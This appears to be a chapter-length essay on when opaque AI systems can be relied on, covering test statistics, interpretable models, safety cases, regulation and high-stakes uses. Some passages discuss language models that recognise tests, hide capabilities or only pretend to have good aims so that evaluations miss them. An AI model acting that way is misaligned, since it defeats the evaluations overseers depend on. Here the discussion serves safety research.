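A record of good results can become misleading when conditions change. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a network used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply on images from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine used in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk.

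A test on new images revealed the fault, which supports relying on results. But the hospital also needed to know the cause, because otherwise it could not tell that buying a new X-ray machine could make the network fail again. Aspirin is easier to rely on because human bodies change much more slowly than hospital equipment.

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data shows another kind of change. A defender of reliability can say that the models were right about how likely patients were to die under the usual treatment. On this view, the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who gets the treatment, and hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which they have tested it. This is good advice, but someone has to notice that the tasks differ, and in the pneumonia project people noticed because they could read one of the rules.

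Rare failures are a problem even when conditions stay the same. If a system has passed *n* independent tests without a failure, its users can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 people has a certain side effect therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Regulators can keep monitoring the drug after approval and withdraw it if they see harm. That works less well for a system whose first failure could kill hundreds of people.

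The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in tests. A drug has the same effect whether or not a patient is in a trial, but a language model may recognise a test, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 80% of them. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. If it recognises all 3,000, the results set no limit.

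*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and nobody needs to interpret it. It adds that people may also care about which cases the model gets wrong. They lose little by relying on a model that fails only where people fail too, but one that fails on cases people find easy may need constant supervision.

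### Reliable for whom?

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of Durán and Formanek's account but think it leaves out the user. Their example is a rescue robot that explores dangerous buildings. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person to a reliable belief and another to an unreliable one.

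The robot also draws a map of radiation, which works for solid sources but not for places such as a laboratory where the contamination isn't confined to solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could walk into danger, even though the map is accurate for everything it was designed to show. An officer who relies on the map's results therefore still needs to understand when it doesn't work, though not how it works.

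Schmidt and Blatt also argue that higher stakes require higher reliability, much as some philosophers think the threshold for understanding depends on context. Remembering that your bank opens on Saturdays may be good enough when a mistake would cost you a small fine, but not when it would be disastrous. For the robot, the share of correct beliefs must be very high, and false alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits.

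Most users can't assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the main parts of the system, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and what the developers have done about them. The proposal therefore requires the certifier, not the police officer, to have a partial understanding of the system.

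### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read from the start. She opposes the common practice of training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. The explanation can't be completely faithful, because then it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

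Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

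A judge who reads these rules can see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. A short model also leaves less room for typing errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

However, Rudin herself notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Courts can't read it because it is secret, so the example doesn't show that a simple model can replace one that is too complicated to understand.

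### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that the most accurate models must be complex. She worked on predicting electrical failures in New York from messy records, some of them more than a century old. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. But readable models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than switching methods did.

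In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models often do so well. Some outcomes are partly random, at least given the available facts. If two people have identical records and only one is arrested again, no model that uses those records can be right about both. When there is much randomness of this kind, many different models end up about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. (Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.)

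The argument doesn't cover tasks with little randomness. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep getting better at recognising chairs. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language. Her claim is therefore strongest for tables of facts about people or machines, and it gives little reason to expect a short, readable replacement for a large language model.

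Even for tables, the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared models on 13 real datasets, using the same kind of score as the pneumonia study. The black boxes averaged 0.917, and a readable model that added up one curve for each fact scored 0.900, so the black boxes correctly ranked about 17 more pairs of cases in every 1,000.

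Selbæk and Hammer also turned explanations of the black boxes into predictors. The best of these scored 0.895, nearly as much as the readable model. They conclude that a black box with an explanation keeps its accuracy and shows nearly as much as a readable model would, though they say this doesn't settle the debate. The score shows that an explanation contains a lot of information, but not that a doctor would notice a dangerous rule in it. Their readable model lacked the terms for pairs of facts that the readable pneumonia model had, so the gap in accuracy may be partly avoidable.

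*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two other comparisons. In 16 drug-research tasks, opaque models were somewhat more accurate. A study of policy decisions found no direct trade-off, but also that supposedly readable models weren't inherently easier to explain. *No silver bullet* goes further and argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models still need explaining. A decision tree with hundreds of branches, for example, is hard to follow.

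Using readable rules can also reduce accuracy more in some cases than in others within one task. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for allocating donated kidneys and passed the cases they left unresolved to a black box. The rules did almost as well as the black box on the kidneys for which their results were most certain. Most of the extra errors came from a less certain group. A hospital could therefore use readable rules where they lose little accuracy and decide separately how to handle the rest.

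Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. Someone who cares only about results could accept either rule, since neither would stop a hospital from using a more accurate black box. The two sides disagree when the black box is better, and then the size of the difference matters. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, from the *Hastings Center Report*, adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. That may be true on average, but explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice in the used-car experiment.

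### Testing what developers understand

Large language models usually have no readable alternative, and test results may not be enough. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) therefore proposed evaluating developers as well as their models. Developers would have to show that they understand "what sort of model they got and why they got it", with more understanding required for more capable models.

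Hubinger was worried about models that deceive their testers. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he explains why he thinks ordinary tests can work for a model's capabilities but probably not for its aims. If a model hides its ability to write malicious code, engineers can train it on that task, which adjusts its weights towards better answers each time it gives a poor one. A model that only pretends to have good aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so training doesn't expose it.

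The difficulty is to say what would count as showing enough understanding. Hubinger wanted a test that would catch dangerous failures without tying developers to one research method, and he found problems with each candidate:

- **Causal scrubbing**, the stricter test for circuits, would let someone pass by claiming that the whole network matters for everything.
- **Auditing games**, like the later search for a planted aim, test whether researchers' tools work. They don't show that anyone understands the particular model a company wants to release.
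- **Predicting behaviour** sounds closer to what people want, but a developer could train a similar model and see what it does. That requires no understanding. Success on ordinary predictions may also not carry over to the rare case that matters.

He later suggested asking developers to fix a fault only by removing training data. This would show that they know where the fault came from, but retraining a large model each time would be very expensive. He also suggested requiring developers to explain each failure after it happens. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins would at least partly meet this standard, but for some failures an explanation would come too late.

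*Giving AIs safe motivations* is more hopeful about studying behaviour, especially if AI systems can do much of the work. Researchers could run far more experiments on a model than on a person. This would make it harder for a model to behave well only in tests, but testers still couldn't try every situation.

Anthropic now follows parts of the proposal but has not turned it into a test with a pass mark. The company examines the internal workings of its models before release. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes a version of its voluntary safety policy that also requires it to seek feedback from internal teams on its reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. These reviews can expose a weak argument, but they don't define how much understanding is enough.

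### Writing down what nobody understands

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, so it doesn't need a single pass mark. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which needs evidence or an openly stated assumption.

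For a model that advises doctors about pneumonia, part of the argument might look like this:

- **Claim:** the model is safe enough to advise doctors on adult patients at this hospital.
- **Evidence:** on 3,000 recent patients, it made no serious errors.
- **Assumption:** future patients will resemble those patients, and the hospital will keep the same X-ray machines.
- **Not understood:** why the model rates some patients with chronic lung disease as low-risk.
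- **Response:** doctors decide about those patients without the model, and the hospital repeats the tests before it replaces a machine.

The hospital may still be able to use the model despite the fourth line, but it must show that the gap doesn't matter for this use, or restrict the use until it doesn't. Staff can also use the assumption to tell when the argument no longer holds. A report that gave only the test result would leave out both the gap and the assumption.

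Like any list of unknowns, a safety case leaves out gaps nobody has noticed. Companies that want to sell a system also have a reason to describe its gaps as harmless. An independent reviewer can help with both problems, especially one who has the construction model and looks for ways the argument could fail.

### What regulators ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices, to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their makers must also provide instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Users need to understand the output well enough to use it, but the article doesn't require them to be able to follow the model's internal workings. A black box could meet this standard in a hospital if the staff knew what the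 output meant and when to distrust it.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If that proposal took effect as drafted, Article 13 does not yet apply to anyone in December 2026. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation. Schmidt and Blatt see this requirement as similar to their construction model.

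The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects different amounts of explanation from AI depending on the AI's role. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts largely by itself, and covers only the first two. It also separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for the crew during a flight. The crew needs more explanation from a system that recommends or makes decisions than from one that only clarifies a display.

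This approach determines how much transparency a particular system needs, which IEEE 7001 leaves open. If the requirement depends on the system's role, a manufacturer that can't explain a model well enough for one role can still use it in a more limited one.

### A commander short of attention

Fixed rules may not cover every decision in a war. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), Wood and Rebera argue that a commander's default should be not to use an opaque system. They consider an exception reasonable if she would otherwise have to make more decisions than she can make well.

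They treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and stress use up. Suppose a commander can handle the present threats but expects to lose control if the enemy opens another front. She should first look for help from her staff or from systems whose behaviour is predictable. If neither is available, she might let an opaque system sort surveillance images, or shoot down incoming missiles but nothing else. The less she understands about the system, the more tightly she should limit where, when and for what she uses it. If she doesn't know enough to set sensible limits, she shouldn't use it at all.

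This is a practical way to adjust a system's role to what people know about it. It also includes the commander's exhaustion as a risk, which comparing only the machines would miss. But the decision depends on how she judges her own limits, and she may misjudge them, as the pilots did with the automatic throttle. Wood and Rebera say that institutional rules should check snap judgments, and that superiors should withhold opaque systems from commanders who lack self-knowledge. Much of the protection would then have to come from training and decisions made before the fighting starts.

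### One model, three jobs

Suppose engineers want to use a language model to sort email, advise doctors and fly an aircraft. They know some of the features it relies on but can't rule out hidden faults. For each job, they have tested it on 3,000 realistic cases without a serious error, so they can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,000.

That is enough for email. Someone who gets 50 messages a day would lose at most one important message every 20 days on average. If the model moves suspicious messages to a folder instead of deleting them, the person can get them back. They need to know that they should check the folder, but not why the model put a message there.

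In a hospital that sees 200 patients a day, the same rate could mean a serious error every five days. That may still be an improvement. If doctors working alone make two serious errors per 1,000 patients, the model would at least halve that number even if the doctors always followed its advice.

But the average doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If 2% of patients have asthma and all the errors affect them, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 overall is 1 in 20 for patients with asthma. The hospital therefore needs to know what information the advice relies on, which patients to test separately, and what changes would make the old tests invalid, though it doesn't need to trace every calculation. If a readable model did equally well, the hospital should choose that one, since its staff could look for such patterns directly.

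For the aircraft, the tests are almost no help in showing that the system is safe enough. If each was a two-hour flight, the engineers have 6,000 hours without a serious error, which limits the error rate to about one in 2,000 hours. Aviation engineers usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure from a given fault in a billion flight hours. To show by testing alone that the system meets that target, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years, and the count would start again whenever someone retrained the model.

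The engineers would have to either prove things about the model that nobody can yet prove about large networks or give it a smaller role. For example, they could let it suggest a speed, and have a short conventional program reject any speed outside the safe range and return control to the ordinary autopilot. They would then need to understand the short program almost completely, but could know much less about the model. The program protects only against the dangers it checks for. If it checks only speed, it would not stop the model from landing the aircraft on an occupied runway.
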